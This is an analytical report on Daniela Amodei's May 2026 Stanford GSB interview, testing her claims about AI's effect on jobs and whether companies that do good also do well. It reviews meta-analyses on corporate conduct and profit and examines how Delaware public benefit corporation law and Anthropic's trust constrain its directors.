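# Daniela Amodei at Stanford Graduate School of Business, May 2026: her claims about AI, business and responsibility, and the evidence for them

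## The talk at Stanford and the person who gave it

Daniela Amodei is the president of Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, and one of its seven founders. On 7 May 2026 she gave an interview in front of students at Stanford Graduate School of Business. The conversation lasted about 47 minutes, and its topics included her literature degree, the difficulty of potty training, the future of work and the price of computing power. She made several claims about AI and business that can be checked against evidence.

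Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat product, through coding and office tools, and through an API, which lets businesses build the model into their own software. Amodei told the audience that businesses supply most of the company's revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It had around 3,000 employees in the month of the talk, according to The Information, up from roughly 300 at the end of 2023. It was also close to selling shares to the public. On 1 June, less than four weeks after the talk, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators draft paperwork for the sale. Amodei therefore had good reason to want people to think well of the company, though that is no reason to disbelieve her.

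Stanford began the series, View From The Top, in 1978. Students conduct the interviews, and the guests mostly talk about leadership. Amodei's interviewer was Gintare Zukauskaite, an MBA student in the class of 2026. In the podcast version, Zukauskaite said she chose Amodei because many of her classmates want to lead in AI and see their lack of a technical background as the main obstacle, and Amodei had helped start one of the leading AI companies without one. Zukauskaite opened by asking the full house who used Claude. When hands went up, Amodei wondered aloud whether the same people would have raised them for ChatGPT if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been sitting there.

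### From literature to Anthropic

Amodei grew up in San Francisco's Mission District and studied English literature at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where she held a classical flute scholarship, according to Cox (2026) in *Dispatch from Anthropic*. She graduated in 2009, during a recession. In her Stanford talk, she recalled thinking at the time, "I have a literature degree and no skills. Who will hire me?" She first worked in international development and global health, then on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill. In 2013 she joined Stripe, a payments company that then had about 40 employees. Cox writes that she began there as a technical recruiter and later managed risk programs.

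In 2018 she followed her older brother Dario, a physicist, to OpenAI, then a small research lab. She rose to vice president of safety and policy while he ran research. In December 2020 the two of them and five colleagues left, and in 2021 the seven started Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. She is the only woman among the founders.

The one part of her biography that people dispute is why they left. When Zukauskaite asked her directly, Amodei said the seven were "running towards something, versus running away from something". She said they wanted a company in which safety and responsibility came first, and it seemed easier to build one than to change the one they were in. Her brother has given a similar account. In a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he advised against arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own.

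A harsher account appeared in September 2026, when the journalist Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people, published a report in The Atlantic. According to 龙's retelling in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Dario Amodei had concluded that OpenAI's leaders, especially Altman, could not be trusted. One grievance was a 2017 plan by colleagues to raise money by auctioning to governments the rights to the company's future artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. (OpenAI's spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such a system to any country.) Other quarrels concerned a list of customers for GPT-3 and the terms of Microsoft's investment. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) draws on the same report and adds that the group planned the new company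 in a private chat channel and code-named the exit talks "The Divorce".

Roose's sources describe the motives of Amodei's brother far more than her own, and a person can run towards one thing and away from another at once. Still, "running towards" is the more flattering explanation. In her last answer of the day, Amodei remembered the founders thinking, "Maybe we should stay. Maybe we could make this work," which suggests they were also running away from a place where things were not going well.

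Her role has grown since the talk. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, names her as chairperson of the board as well as president. 凤凰网科技's *从拒绝马斯克到掌管Anthropic，这对兄妹的故事比AI更离奇* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that her brother, the chief executive, has one direct subordinate, while she runs daily operations and the whole executive team. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares and that all seven have promised to give away most of their wealth. After the shares began trading in November, Hinchliffe's *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman* (2026) put her fortune at $24 billion.

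### The conversation in order

Zukauskaite started with Amodei's career. Amodei called herself a generalist and said the quality that matters is being curious across many disciplines while wanting to have an effect on the world. Smart, curious people who want to be helpful, she said, are "the description of every role except for engineer, at a startup". At OpenAI she learned the technical vocabulary by asking questions until she understood the answers. She could not have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3, the language models of those years, so she looked for things she could do better than the researchers, which she called comparative advantage.

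This was the most welcome part of the talk for an audience of business students, but her own account includes some reasons for caution. She had spent almost six years among engineers at Stripe, and her brother was a physicist. She described the other five founders as engineers or researchers, though Cox notes that one of them became head of policy. Anthropic's founding team of seven therefore had one generalist, or perhaps two. A generalist can clearly thrive in such a company, but we can't tell from her story how many it needs.

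After discussing the departure from OpenAI, Amodei gave three pieces of advice on choosing a co-founder. The first was to consider how potential co-founders fight. She and her brother have been quarrelling and making up for almost 40 years, since she used to steal his toys, and neither doubts that they will love each other at the end of it. The second was to check that both people want to build the same thing. If they went into separate rooms and drew the company, she said, they should not come out with one unicorn and one platypus. The third was to go on vacation together and share a room before signing anything, because anyone who needs a second vacation to recover from the first has probably found the wrong partner.

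She called herself extremely lucky, and the details support this. She had known two of the other founders for about 15 years. Two had been roommates, two had worked together during their doctorates, and all five had reported to her or her brother at OpenAI, most of them to both. Very few new founders can assemble a group like that, so the vacation is the part of her advice that others can use. Burleigh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei says entrepreneurs should go on vacation*, compared the advice with that of other founders, and the comparison helps Amodei's case. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in 2009 that founders wished they had paid more attention to character and commitment than to ability, especially when their company had failed. Graham could learn from failed companies, which a single success story like Anthropic's doesn't allow. Two investors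 whom Burleigh mentions, Jeff Rosenthal and Patrick Maloney, did something close to the unicorn test. Before starting their firm, each wrote down a vision of it, including office schedules, and they exchanged the notes. Andy Dunn, a co-founder of the clothing company Bonobos, warns against partners who are too alike, which Amodei did not do. The two views fit together reasonably well if partners share a goal and differ in skills.

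The interview then turned to Anthropic's reputation for AI safety. Amodei defined safety as "a form of radical responsibility for the technology that we're developing" and gave social media as a warning. She said the people who built those platforms did not set out to give teenage girls eating disorders, but chose to measure growth and built towards it. An AI company, she said, can learn from that and try to imagine harms beforehand. She listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and risks to child safety, election integrity and users' well-being. The risk of cyberattacks was the reason Anthropic had held back its newest model, Mythos.

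Asked whether safety costs money, Amodei said it costs less than people would expect, because business customers do not want a model that makes things up or behaves unpredictably. She said safety and business aims had until recently been "100% in alignment". Models now improve so fast, she said, that Anthropic sometimes needs more time to understand the risks than its customers want to give it, and she called discussing this with them uncomfortable.

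Amodei was more confident about AI's present effect on jobs than about its future effect. She said that some jobs will disappear and others will appear. So far, she said, the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on what people use Claude for, shows AI mostly complementing people's skills. It replaces them in "a very vanishingly small number of cases", chiefly in customer service. Chief executives ask her whether a daughter at Stanford should still major in computer science. She tells them that nobody knows, but guesses that software developers will survive, writing less code and spending more time with customers and product managers. Asked how society should prepare, she said she wanted companies to publish what they see, people to experiment with new connections between work and meaning, and governments and universities to join a debate that technology companies cannot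 settle alone.

Zukauskaite asked what holds back adoption outside Silicon Valley. Amodei replied that AI users are more often college-educated, male and well-off, and that people in developing countries are much more hopeful about the technology than people in rich ones. "What do we do with this information?" she said. "I have no idea." The talk then turned to what people lose by delegating too much. Amodei cited Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 people, some of whom reported feeling that they weren't engaging their brains because they didn't need to. As a remedy, she suggested learning mode, a setting in which Claude guides a student through a problem instead of giving the answer.

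She then predicted that jobs made up of specific tasks, such as those of a financial analyst, a developer or a copy editor, will change a great deal. Because people like to be with other people, she said, the ability to explain, listen and understand someone else will become more valuable as AI takes over the routine work. She said that you could ask Claude for the code but would still choose to talk to the developer who can tell you why something broke. Her main example was medicine, where we now choose doctors for their skill at diagnosis. She expected AI to get very good at diagnosis, leaving doctors to examine patients, understand how they feel and help them. She said that a reasonable body of medical literature finds better results among patients who like their doctors, and she expected bedside manner to become "five times more important".

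The economic reasoning is sound but limited: when one ingredient of a service becomes cheap, the scarce ingredient tends to gain in value. The medical evidence, as she told it, is weaker support. Recovering patients have good reason to like their doctors, so the recovery could be causing the liking, and she worded her own explanation, that well-liked doctors try harder, as a guess. Her "five times" is not a measured figure. But she has held the general view since at least February, when Ma (2026) reported it in *Anthropic cofounder says studying the humanities will be ‘more important than ever’*.

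Amodei herself cast the most doubt on the forecast a minute later, when Zukauskaite asked which uses of AI excited her personally. She laughed at herself for having believed, as she said everyone does, that AI would spare her own job. As a career manager, she had thought people would want to report to her and not to Claude. Then she described how well Claude does part of a manager's work. When she writes performance reviews, she uploads three or four years of material about the employee, and the model picks out an issue that has kept coming up between them, which she had missed because she was too close to it. She also uploads her staff's feedback about her, and has received a gentle suggestion that she has not improved on some point in a year and might want coaching.

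She had told a sharper version of this story in January, in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She recalled asking Claude how to coach an employee through a difficult situation, and realising from the quality of the answer: "My report could have asked you that question." If AI can already give good advice about people, we can't assume that skill with people is beyond it, so her forecast has to rest on her other argument, that we prefer human company even when a machine's advice is as good. That may be true, but her only evidence for it was the observation that we are social creatures. Her praise of Claude as a coach is one user's experience of her own company's product, and she did not say whether the employees knew where their reviews went.

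Amodei closed the main interview by advising founders to work on something they cared about so much that they would run through walls for it, because there would be stretches that were no fun and they would need to remember why they began. She had used more criteria in her own career, telling Zukauskaite that she had looked for work she found interesting, was good at and thought would have a large effect. She left global health, which she cared about, because she was not having enough effect and needed skills, so a student who followed her example would sometimes leave work they were passionate about. She also said that being in business need not conflict with doing good, an idea that became the headline of the day. She called this a very new concept. Some people feel that only mean people can build a company, she said, but she had come to think nearly the opposite, that the desire to do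 good is "a strong correlate with actually doing well".

Three students then asked questions. The first asked whether she worried most about an AI bubble in company valuations, infrastructure spending, or the pace of progress. She chose spending, because AI companies must buy computing power far in advance on the expectation that revenue will pay for it, and "we could absolutely be wrong". The second asked about regulation. She said that some rules make no sense and others are critical, and that she feared the subject had already become partisan. The last asked how people should protect sensitive data such as health records. Amodei said that the duty falls first on companies, and that Claude carries no advertisements partly because people's conversations with AI are so intimate. She added that Claude had been right more often than her doctors about complex cases, but that she would never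 act on its advice without asking a professional.

The event ended with a round of quick questions. Amodei said she would major in literature again, and she recommended *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. She also said Anthropic might have been called Sparrow Systems. The best advice she had ever received, she said, came from a friend she phoned while deciding whether to leave OpenAI, who told her she already knew the answer.

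### The record and the reactions

The quotations from the talk come from the transcript that McDowell (2026), the producer of the podcast, published for the business school on 29 June. Software made the transcript and an editor tidied it lightly, but it contains slips, one of which matters. Amodei contrasts the student who lets AI do the homework with the student who uses it as a tutor, then describes people who turn their brains off, and then hopes the industry will choose "the second versus the first". Taken literally, "the second" refers to people turning their brains off, but she had named cheating first and tutoring second a moment earlier, so it is clear enough that she means tutoring. *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a third-party copyedited version by The Transcript Desk, fixes this by reversing the two words but introduces worse errors. It changes "Claude"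 to "cloud services" and has Amodei describe all seven founders, including herself, as engineers or researchers.

*Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026), in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, went online at 12:35 a.m. on 8 May, which is how we know the date of the talk. Most of its quotations differ from the transcript only in small words, but one changes the sense. In the transcript, Amodei says of the human desire to learn that AI, "if used incorrectly, can sort of disable that". The newspaper quotes her as saying "it has a cognitive effect", which sounds like a scientific finding and leaves out the desire to learn. The article also dates the departure from OpenAI to 2021, a few months late, and presents her advice to founders as her closing message, although the students' questions came after it.

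Two people in the audience spoke to The Stanford Daily. Varun Vobilisetty, an MBA student, found Amodei's conviction about following a passion "very real and grounding" in a room full of people anxiously rethinking their careers. Jared Morrison, a master's student, was excited to hear how much computing AI would need in the future, a subject Amodei had raised as the industry's most reasonable worry.

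Zukauskaite admired Amodei and was struck by how humble and open she was. She had heard Amodei answer the question about safety and revenue many times, but asked it because the students had not heard the answer. Afterwards, she said that a company that puts safety ahead of speed may fall behind and lose its influence over competitors that don't, a difficulty she had not raised on stage. She also didn't ask for figures or studies to support any of the claims, which is normal for the format.

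Press coverage of the talk mostly focused on the vacation advice. Amodei returned to the larger theme in November, at the Nasdaq ceremony for Anthropic's shares. Hinchliffe heard her address people who are uneasy about AI. She said the technology needed them, "not your trust, not your use, but your voice".

### Her claims and how to test them

Amodei supported her claims in different ways. What she said about jobs and people's fears rests on two named datasets, both of which Anthropic collected. Other claims rest on her experience as an executive or a patient. She cited no evidence for the link between doing good and doing well, the claim that opened The Stanford Daily's report, and said only that she increasingly felt it was true.

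| What she claimed | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Companies that want to do good tend to do well. | Studies that compare conduct and profit across many firms |
| Anthropic became a public benefit corporation in order to put safety and responsibility first. | Its charter, the rules of the trust that helps choose its board, and its published commitments |
| Safety and revenue agreed completely until recently and now conflict mainly over time. | Anthropic's own decisions in cases where one threatened the other |
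| AI so far mostly complements workers and replaces very few. | Records of what people use Claude for, and data on hiring |
| Much of the anxiety about AI comes from a sense of no longer using one's own mind. | Anthropic's 81,000 interviews |
| People in developing countries are more optimistic about AI than people in rich ones. | The same interviews, and polls that sample whole populations |
| AI users are more often male, college-educated and well-off. | Polls of the general public |
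| AI can make students smarter as a tutor and can disable the wish to learn if they misuse it. | Experiments that assign some students to AI and others to work without it |
| Claude has been right more often than her doctors about complex cases. | Experiments that compare the diagnoses of AI models, doctors and patients who consult AI |

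## Do companies that do good also do well? Studies across many firms

In her closing remarks, Amodei combined three claims about business and doing good that need quite different evidence. The first is that the two can go together (compatibility). The second is that this idea is new (novelty); in McDowell's transcript, she dates it to the past five to ten years. The third is that wanting to do good is a "strong correlate" of doing well (correlation).

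One company that made money and did good, such as Cadbury, is enough to prove that the two are compatible. From the 1890s George Cadbury built houses with gardens beside the family's chocolate factory near Birmingham, and the family went on selling chocolate at a profit. Profit and doing good may still conflict in other companies, or at other times in the same company.

A correlation between doing good and doing well is a claim about companies in general, including those that failed. Suppose that 1,000 founders want to do good, another 1,000 care only about money, and 100 in each group build a large company. The correlation is then zero, but a speaker could still tell stories about the 100 well-meaning founders who succeeded. If 200 of the money-minded founders had succeeded, the correlation would be negative, and the speaker could tell the same stories. To measure the correlation, we have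 to count successes and failures in both groups, so adding more admired founders to Amodei's list would not help. Her impression presumably comes from the founders she meets, and failed founders are harder to meet.

### An old idea

Amodei's claim that this idea is new is the easiest to check, and it is wrong. George Fox, who founded the Quakers, wrote in his journal that customers in the 1650s at first avoided Quaker shopkeepers because of their odd manners. Then people noticed that Quakers didn't cheat, and that they treated a child on an errand as fairly as an adult. Soon customers were asking where they could find a Quaker draper or tailor. Fox's account contains the same idea more than 350 years before Amodei called it new, and it also explains why honest dealing helps a business, which is that it attracts buyers who can't easily check what they are buying. Amodei makes much the same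 argument when she says that business customers want safe models.

Quaker families built Barclays and Lloyds as well as Cadbury, Fry and Rowntree. The phrase "doing well by doing good" was already a cliché by 1953, when the satirist Tom Lehrer used it in a song about a drug dealer.

The idea of corporate responsibility already had supporters in 1970, when the economist Milton Friedman attacked it in The New York Times Magazine. Friedman argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while obeying the rules of the game. An executive who spends company money on social causes is spending other people's money, he said, and nobody elected the executive to do so. But he accepted that doing good can also be profitable, as when a large employer in a small town pays for local amenities that help it attract good workers. He objected to companies presenting this kind of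 self-interest as virtue.

R. Edward Freeman, a philosopher who taught in business schools, set out the friendlier view in his textbook *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). He held that managers must attend to everyone who can affect a company or is affected by it, as part of running it well and not as charity. In 2011 Michael Porter and Mark Kramer argued in the Harvard Business Review that companies could profit by solving social problems, which they called "creating shared value".

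A more charitable reading is that the idea has new followers and a new legal form. She also said that there is more appetite for it today, which is probably true. Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, cite an estimate that funds that apply some social or environmental test to their investments held more than $30 trillion, almost 30% of the world's professionally managed assets. The public benefit corporation, the form that Anthropic chose, also dates from this century.

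### How strong is the correlation?

Researchers have been looking for a link between companies' conduct and their profits since the early 1970s. They score each company on its conduct, called corporate social performance in older studies and ESG (environmental, social and governance) in newer ones, and on its financial results. They then calculate the correlation coefficient, r, between the two scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise together in an exact straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

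The square of a correlation, r, is the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.1 therefore accounts for 1% of the variation in companies' financial results, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. With no correlation, a company picked at random from the better-behaved half has a 50% chance of also being in the more profitable half. If both scores follow a bell curve, that chance rises to about 53% when r is 0.1 and 67% when it is 0.5. By a common convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. Amodei was speaking loosely, but a "strong correlate" in the ordinary statistical sense would be somewhere near 0.5.

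A single study of a few hundred companies can easily be far off by chance, so meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, provide better evidence. *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003) pooled 52 studies with 33,878 observations. *Does it pay to be good*, by Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh, pooled 251 studies. In 2015 Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen examined 60 earlier reviews, covering about 2,200 separate studies, and calculated an average correlation from the 25 reviews that were meta-analyses.

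| Review | Average correlation as measured | Share of variation | Correlation after correcting for noisy scores | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 0.18 | 3% | 0.36 | 13% |
| *Does it pay to be good* | 0.11 | 1% | none given | |
| Friede, Busch and Bassen | 0.11 | 1% | 0.15 | 2% |

All of these are positive, but none is strong. Margolis and his co-authors also found that the 106 studies from the most recent decade gave even smaller results than the earlier ones.

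The highest number in the table needs explaining because it is the one people repeat. TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008), a business school's summary of the paper by Orlitzky and colleagues, gives the "true score" correlation of 0.3648 but not the measured 0.18. The reasoning behind the correction is reasonable. Noise in the scores for conduct and profit hides part of any relation between them. To undo this, researchers divide the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. Going from 0.18 to 0.36 means dividing by about 0.5, which amounts to assuming that half the variation in each score is noise.

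Some correction for noise is right if we want to know whether real goodness goes with real success, and its size depends on how well we can estimate the noise. But a student choosing an employer or an investor choosing a share has only the noisy scores, so the uncorrected 0.18 is the relevant figure for them. Even the corrected figure is below 0.5, and the later, much larger review arrived at a figure less than half as large.

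ESG ratings are noisy. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies in 2022 and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs. At that correlation, two agencies' ratings share less than 30% of their variation. This disagreement makes it hard to find out whether good companies prosper. *The Lock‐In Effect on ESG and Business Performance Relationship* (Mendonça, Roberto and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 252 effects, has researchers' choice of measure as one of its main subjects. *Why Do ESG Disagree?* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists measurement among the main unsolved problems. It concludes that ESG seems to affect financial outcomes mostly indirectly, such as through the return that investors demand for bearing risk.

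The strength of the link depends on how "good" and "well" are measured. Orlitzky and colleagues found a closer link when "good" meant a high place in a reputation index. But the people who fill in reputation surveys know which companies are making money, and that may influence their opinion of the companies' conduct. The link was also closer when "well" meant accounting profit instead of share price. This difference makes sense even if good conduct raises profits. Once investors expect a company to profit from treating people well, they bid up its shares, and whoever buys at the higher price gets only an ordinary return.

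Results vary with the kind of journal too. In *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015), Orlitzky sorted the same 33,878 observations by the kind of journal they had appeared in. The average correlation in economics, finance and accounting journals was about half that in journals on business ethics and society. Since the choice of journal doesn't change how companies behave, the difference must come from the researchers, the editors or the methods that each field prefers.

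Advocates often prefer to count studies. Friede, Busch and Bassen reported that roughly 90% of studies find a "nonnegative" relation, a category that includes studies finding no relation. In the reviews that sorted studies by their result, 48% of the studies found a positive relation, 45% found no clear relation and 7% found a negative one. Among studies of investment portfolios and funds, the positive share was only 16%. Friede, Busch and Bassen reasonably suggested that fees and market movements swamp any small advantage. They acknowledged support from Deutsche Bank's asset management arm and the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, both of which have an interest in the answer.

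Still, negative results are rare in these counts, and we would expect them to be common if good works were simply a cost. Researchers at New York University's business school surveyed a further 1,141 papers and 27 reviews from 2015 to 2020, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Sustainability and Sustainable Finance Generate Better Financial Performance?* (2020). In the full paper, *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?*, they argue that the evidence is usually called mixed because people lump together results for companies and results for investors. They found that companies that invest in sustainability tend to get better financial results, while investors who buy ESG funds earn about the same as other investors.

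This is the best evidence for Amodei's side, but it supports the claim that doing good and doing well are compatible much better than the claim that they are strongly correlated. A small average advantage could still be worth having, since a company that gains a little on its competitors every year ends up well ahead. But that depends on good conduct causing the advantage, which a correlation cannot show.

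### Which comes first, the good or the money?

Profitable companies can afford day-care centres, cleaner chimneys and staff to answer rating agencies' questionnaires, all of which struggling companies cut first. This is reverse causation, where profits pay for good works, and it produces the same correlation as if good works raised profits. Competent managers may also produce both profits and good works, with neither causing the other.

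The obvious check is whether good conduct or good financial results come first. Orlitzky and colleagues thought that each influenced the other. The newest large review, *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance* (2026), covers 82 studies with 152 effects and is more favourable to Amodei. It found that good conduct was associated with better financial results later, but good financial results were not reliably associated with better conduct later. It also found no sign that journals had held back unfavourable studies. The order of events counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that companies become generous after they get rich. It doesn't rule out competent management as the cause of both, because a company with good managers this year will probably have them next year as well.

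Berchicci and King found a neater way to separate the possibilities. They started with six influential papers from the same journal that used the same ratings of conduct and the same source of financial data but reached conflicting conclusions. One found that good conduct pays. Another found no effect after allowing for spending on research and development, which may raise profits and may also be more common in well-behaved companies. Others found that good conduct pays only for companies that do little research, or only for the best and the worst behaved.

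Berchicci and King listed the choices that the six sets of authors had made. There were two measures of financial success, four ways of scoring conduct, three shapes that the relation might take, 96 sets of control variables, and a choice between comparing companies with each other and comparing each company with itself in other years. Multiplied together these give 4,608 analyses, or 3,200 after removing duplicates. They ran all 3,200 on data covering 2,024 companies between 1991 and 2015. (The final version, *Building knowledge by mapping model uncertainty in six studies* (2022), came out in the same journal as the six papers.)

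A researcher who picked one of these analyses at random would have had about an even chance of finding a significant positive link, which may explain why so many published studies found one. Most of the choices hardly affected the result. All four ways of scoring conduct gave similar answers, and allowing for research spending did not remove the link. The choice of comparison did matter. Better-behaved companies tended to do better than other companies, but when Berchicci and King compared each company only with itself over time, fewer than 1% of the analyses gave a positive estimate, and none of those was statistically significant. The rest gave negative estimates, about 6% of which were significant.

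If one company has always been decent and profitable and another has always been neither, comparing the two gives a positive correlation. But when the decent company becomes more decent, its profits don't rise, and may dip. We should expect this pattern if some lasting feature of the company, such as its managers or its industry, produces both the decency and the profit. Defenders can reply that a company pays for good conduct at once and may wait ten years for the reward, so year-to-year comparisons will include the cost but not the benefit. This is a fair point, and the yearly comparisons can't rule out a slow effect. They do show that the positive results from comparing different companies deserve much less weight than their number suggests.

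The most famous study on the other side followed companies from 1993 to 2010. Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim reported in 2014 that "high sustainability" companies had significantly outperformed a matched group over that period, in both share returns and accounting profit. Al Gore cited the study in favour of sustainable investing. King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance*, tried to reproduce the financial results and could not. The 2014 paper left out details he needed, and its authors did not answer his emails, so he built 1,600 versions of the comparison to cover the ways they might have done it. He found no reliable evidence of an advantage. He also found that the original paper reported no significance test for four of its six financial comparisons, and that another important test appeared to contain a mistake. He says the authors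 acknowledged in September 2025 that they had not used the method their paper described.

The same study shows how survivorship bias enters such research. To be included, a company had to publish accounts for every year from 1993 to 2010. This rule excluded 194 of King's 630 companies. He could find the reason for 170 of them, which had been too young in 1993 or had merged, failed, gone private or been acquired before the period ended. A sample like this would omit companies ruined by either generosity or fraud, so we can't tell which way the omissions bias the result. At most, the result applies to companies that lasted 18 years, so it offers little reassurance to a student about to start one.

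Some of the best-known advocates have become cautious. Berchicci and King note that Porter and Kramer, who had promoted shared value, wrote with Serafeim in 2019 that they believed no study had found credible evidence linking social performance to "alpha", the part of a share's return that ordinary market risks don't explain.

Assigning good conduct to some companies at random would show whether it improves financial performance. Nobody can do that, but Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, came close by studying narrow shareholder votes. Shareholders of American companies can propose social policies, such as a report on emissions or a rule against discrimination, and vote on them at the annual meeting. A company where a proposal gets 51% of the vote probably differs very little from one where it gets 49%, so which of them passes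 it is more or less luck. If the two then perform differently, the vote is a plausible cause. Prior wealth can't explain the difference, because companies just above and just below 50% were equally rich on average.

Flammer found that share prices responded better when a proposal narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed. Accounting results were also better afterwards, which she traced to more productive workers and faster sales growth. This is the strongest evidence that good conduct can increase profits, rather than just being correlated with them. Other economists who later used the same design confirmed the jump in share price on the day of the vote but found no significant change in long-term financial performance. They suggested that some companies adopt such proposals as a gesture. Most of these proposals only advise the board, so a company can change very little after one passes.

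Even if the gain is real, some of it may come at competitors' expense. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, applied the close-vote method to the rivals of the companies that voted. When a proposal narrowly passed, the rivals' shares did worse than when one narrowly failed, and the rivals' own conduct scores rose the following year, most of all where competition was fierce. Investors seem to have expected the rivals either to lose business to the better-behaved company or to have to spend money to keep up with it. If so, one company can do well by doing good while companies as a whole gain much less. The public might still benefit, since the rivals' conduct improves too.

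This research also measures something different from what Amodei described. She spoke of the desire to do good, to people who might start companies, while the studies mostly score the policies and reputations of large public companies. Flammer's design is even further from a founder's desires, because the managers of these companies usually oppose the proposals. If forcing responsibility on reluctant managers raises profits, that doesn't show whether idealists make better founders. Nobody has measured the motives of thousands of new founders and then tracked which of them succeeded.

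One finding comes closer to Anthropic's case. In *Does it pay to be good*, Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh looked for conditions that strengthened the link between conduct and profit, and only one made a marked difference. Companies suffered financially when the public learned of their misdeeds. Much of what Amodei means by doing good is avoiding harm, such as a cyberattack carried out with Claude, and the evidence that avoiding harm pays is stronger than the evidence that generosity does. But the penalty falls on misdeeds that become public. A company that could hide the harm, or leave other people to bear it, would face much less financial risk.

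## What Anthropic's charter, trust and published commitments require

By "radical responsibility" Amodei meant imagining the harms of a technology before they happen, which she thought the builders of social media had failed to do. But imagining harms is not enough. In 2019 researchers at Facebook wrote on an internal slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public found out in 2021, after an employee, Frances Haugen, copied thousands of documents. (Facebook said the press had misread its research.) The company had evidence of a harm and still had good commercial reasons to carry on. An AI company could imagine harms very well and end up in the same position, so we also need to know what would make it act carefully when doing so costs money.

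At Stanford, Amodei discussed Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation. In McDowell's transcript, she says the founders expected AI to create a lot of economic value, wanted to "do this the right way", and took a while to find a legal form that expressed both. Anthropic's charter supports her account. Willison (2026) examined copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. The earliest, from 2021, already commits the company to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions change the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version defines "responsibly", so the new wording probably changes little, but it shows that the company can rewrite its purpose.

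### What Delaware law asks of the directors

A Delaware public benefit corporation must name a specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes on its cover. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and it treats directors as having done their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

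The law protects directors who want to put safety first much better than it compels other directors to do so. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months because they feared cyberattacks, and the delay cost $10 billion, a shareholder who sued over the lost money would almost certainly lose. If they instead released the model at once because they wanted the $10 billion, a shareholder who sued on humanity's behalf would almost certainly lose too, as long as the directors had read and discussed the safety reports. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) similarly describes the corporate form as one that allows a board to pursue profit and a mission together.

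Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Two percent of the company would have cost roughly $28 billion, so going public made the duty much easier to enforce. Someone harmed by Claude can sue under ordinary law, such as product liability, but can't sue the directors for balancing badly, because the directors owe the public no duty that the public can enforce. Delaware's attorney general also doesn't supervise public benefit corporations the way the office supervises charities.

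If shareholders won, a court could declare that the directors had broken their duty or block a particular decision, but it would be very unlikely to dictate how much the company must spend on safety. Damages are also unlikely, because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying them for most failures of judgment, and the law treats a failure to balance as one of these unless the charter says otherwise. Such cases are rare, so nobody knows how strict a court would be with an AI company.

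At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its goals for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. The directors choose the standards and make the assessment. The law doesn't require the company to hire an outside auditor or publish the statement.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 the default has been a simple majority, together with the board's approval. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up the equivalent status under Nevada law in 2024, and the public learned of it from CNBC more than a year later. Anthropic has made giving up the status harder for itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that changing the company's structure takes substantial agreement among several parties.

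Part of Milton Friedman's complaint about executives who spend other people's money on good causes doesn't apply to a public benefit corporation, because anyone who buys its shares knows beforehand that profit is not its only aim. But OpenAI's commercial arm has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so the form alone doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually responsible.

### Who chooses the directors

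Since the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters who chooses them. Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026, though one of them needs a further approval. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

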